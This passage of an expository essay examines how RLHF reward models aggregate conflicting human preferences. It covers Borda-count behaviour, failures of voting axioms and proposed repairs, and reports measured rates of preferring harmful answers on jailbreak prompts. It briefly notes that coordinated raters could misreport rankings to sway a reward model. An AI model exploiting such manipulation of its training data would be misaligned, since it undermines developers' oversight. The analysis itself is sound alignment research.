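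Changing the formula would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only comparisons, without knowing who made them, can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data. The information about how much people care is simply missing. (The averages in the table also presuppose a common scale for different people's utilities, as the utilitarian reading of Harsanyi's theorem does.)

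Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores fitted to pooled data rank options correctly by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, with mild restrictions on its shape. This condition, which resembles the original random utility model, is plausible if raters disagree mainly because they get tired or misread things. It fails in the grant example, because people differ far more about the answer that mentions the grant than about the one that doesn't.

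Ignoring intensity has advantages too. If a chatbot weighted preferences by their strength, people with extreme views would have more influence, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Raters could also exaggerate. Giving every comparison one vote is a defensible rule for combining opinions, but developers who use it should not describe the resulting scores as average utility.

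### Reward models as Borda counts

With more than two answers, pooled fitting amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the equivalence to work from 2009.

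When the fit is as good as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, since otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by how often they won.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

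| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, and the fitted formula predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although only 40 percent do.

Many people would accept B as a fair compromise, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent. The outcome's dependence on C, which no rater ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A would win. If the data included half as many comparisons with C as comparisons between A and B, A and B would tie. A reward model's ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on how many bad answers the developers happened to sample. The formula satisfies IIA for any fixed set of scores, but the scores depend on irrelevant alternatives.

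The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who favour A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 40 percent and C's rises to 50 percent, so A wins. A paid rater with no stake in the result has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who rate answers on a contested topic might.

### Which voting axioms fail

Real reward models cannot give each answer any score they like, because they must generalise from the features of answers they have seen to new ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They test two axioms from the theory of voting:

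- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the reward model should produce that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency, as the last example showed. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the logit formula can violate both. They prove the same for a broad class of other fitting methods that penalise wrong predictions more heavily the further off they are.

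Their proof uses a small example, which is easier to follow with labels. Let the two features be warmth and detail. Of the raters, 60 percent like warmth but care much more about detail, while 40 percent dislike warmth and are indifferent to detail. Three answers have these features:

| Answer | Warmth | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the answers a, b, c and the minority ranks them c, b, a, so every comparison splits 60 to 40 in favour of the warmer answer. The split is the same whether the two answers have equal detail (a and b) or not (b and c). The best fit therefore gives warmth a weight of 0.27 and detail a weight of 0.

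Suppose each answer also has a close variant, and the variant of c is very slightly cooler and more detailed. The majority likes the extra detail and the minority likes the reduced warmth, so everyone prefers this variant to c. But the two answers are so similar that this unanimous comparison has almost no effect on the weights. The reward model still gives positive weight to warmth and none to detail, so it scores the variant below c. Like Kirman's representative agent, the reward model reverses a preference shared by everyone it represents.

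The mistake is tiny for this pair, but a training algorithm that follows the scores would keep adding warmth and never learn to add detail, which most raters care about more. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because a large neural network can learn new features during training and so has more freedom than a weighted sum of two features. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

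They also propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. The rule gives each answer a *Copeland score*, which is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. It then ranks the answers from the top down. At each position, it chooses the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of feature weights could place there, and it never ranks an answer below one that everyone considers worse. Checking what the weights allow requires solving small optimisation problems, and the number of these grows with the square of the number of answers.

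*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) develops a more practical algorithm. On synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm violated the two axioms less often than the logit formula when both used the same kind of weighted sum. It can also handle incomplete rankings and cyclic majorities. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to non-linear reward models and how to run it efficiently with many answers, both of which developers of large language models would need.

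Pareto optimality has a much better claim than majority consistency to be a value judgement that everyone should accept. In the Pell Grant example, majority consistency requires the reward model to leave out the grant, because 80 percent of raters prefer it left out. A rule that follows majorities more faithfully would not solve the problem for a developer who worries about minorities with a lot at stake.

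### Replies and repairs

One reply is to keep the logit formula but correct for how the answers were sampled. In 2025 Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data, so that ten near-copies count roughly as one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites this as a way to make the fitted ranking robust to copies. The reweighting would not help if the data contained many bad answers that were all different.

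Another option is to give up scores. *Nash learning from human feedback*, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, is a way to find a model whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against those of any rival model. With the cyclic preferences described above, that model would give each of A, B and C a third of the time. But the method uses only comparisons, so like the Borda count it gives no extra weight to people who care a lot.

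Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores but have the reward model estimate a range for each answer, which should be wide where raters disagree. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They removed the labels that distinguish the two halves, so the mixed data looked like the opinions of two groups. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

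| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, pessimistic score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
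| Flexible distribution, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of the estimated range. The reduction in harmful choices came from using this score, not from estimating a range, since the average scores did slightly worse than the standard model. The pessimistic score marks down answers that one set of raters would strongly dislike. This makes sense for harmful answers, but on a political question it would favour whatever offends the fewest people, which is a separate value judgement that developers would have to defend.

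If developers know which group of people each comparison comes from, they can train a separate reward model for each group, as they often do for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues took a similar approach and trained the language model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst. If developers don't know the groups, they can fit a mixed model that infers them, but they need several comparisons from each rater to see which opinions go together.

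Developers who train a separate model for each group still have to decide how to combine the scores. The logit formula measures scores in units of noise, so a group's scores depend on how consistently its members choose. Suppose one group prefers A in 99 percent of comparisons and an equally large group prefers B in 75 percent. The score gaps are 4.6 and 1.1, and adding them favours A. But the first group may agree about something trivial, while the second may be divided about something that matters a great deal to its members. Collecting more comparisons won't show how much is at stake for each group, so developers need other evidence, such as ratings of how much an answer would help or harm the person who asked.

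The best defence of the single reward model is that it predicts choices about as well as more complicated models. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2 percent, against 66.2 to 68.4 percent for models that estimated a range of rewards for each answer. Xu and colleagues also accept that assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does little harm in standard RLHF with pairs of answers. The simple formula is probably good enough for ranking answers to a factual question, where raters mostly agree and any disagreement comes from carelessness.

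Predictive accuracy is much less informative on contested questions. In the Pell Grant example, a reward model that always favours leaving out the grant predicts 80 percent of choices correctly, and no model could do better without knowing who is asking. Yet that reward model also favours withholding the information from the students who need it.
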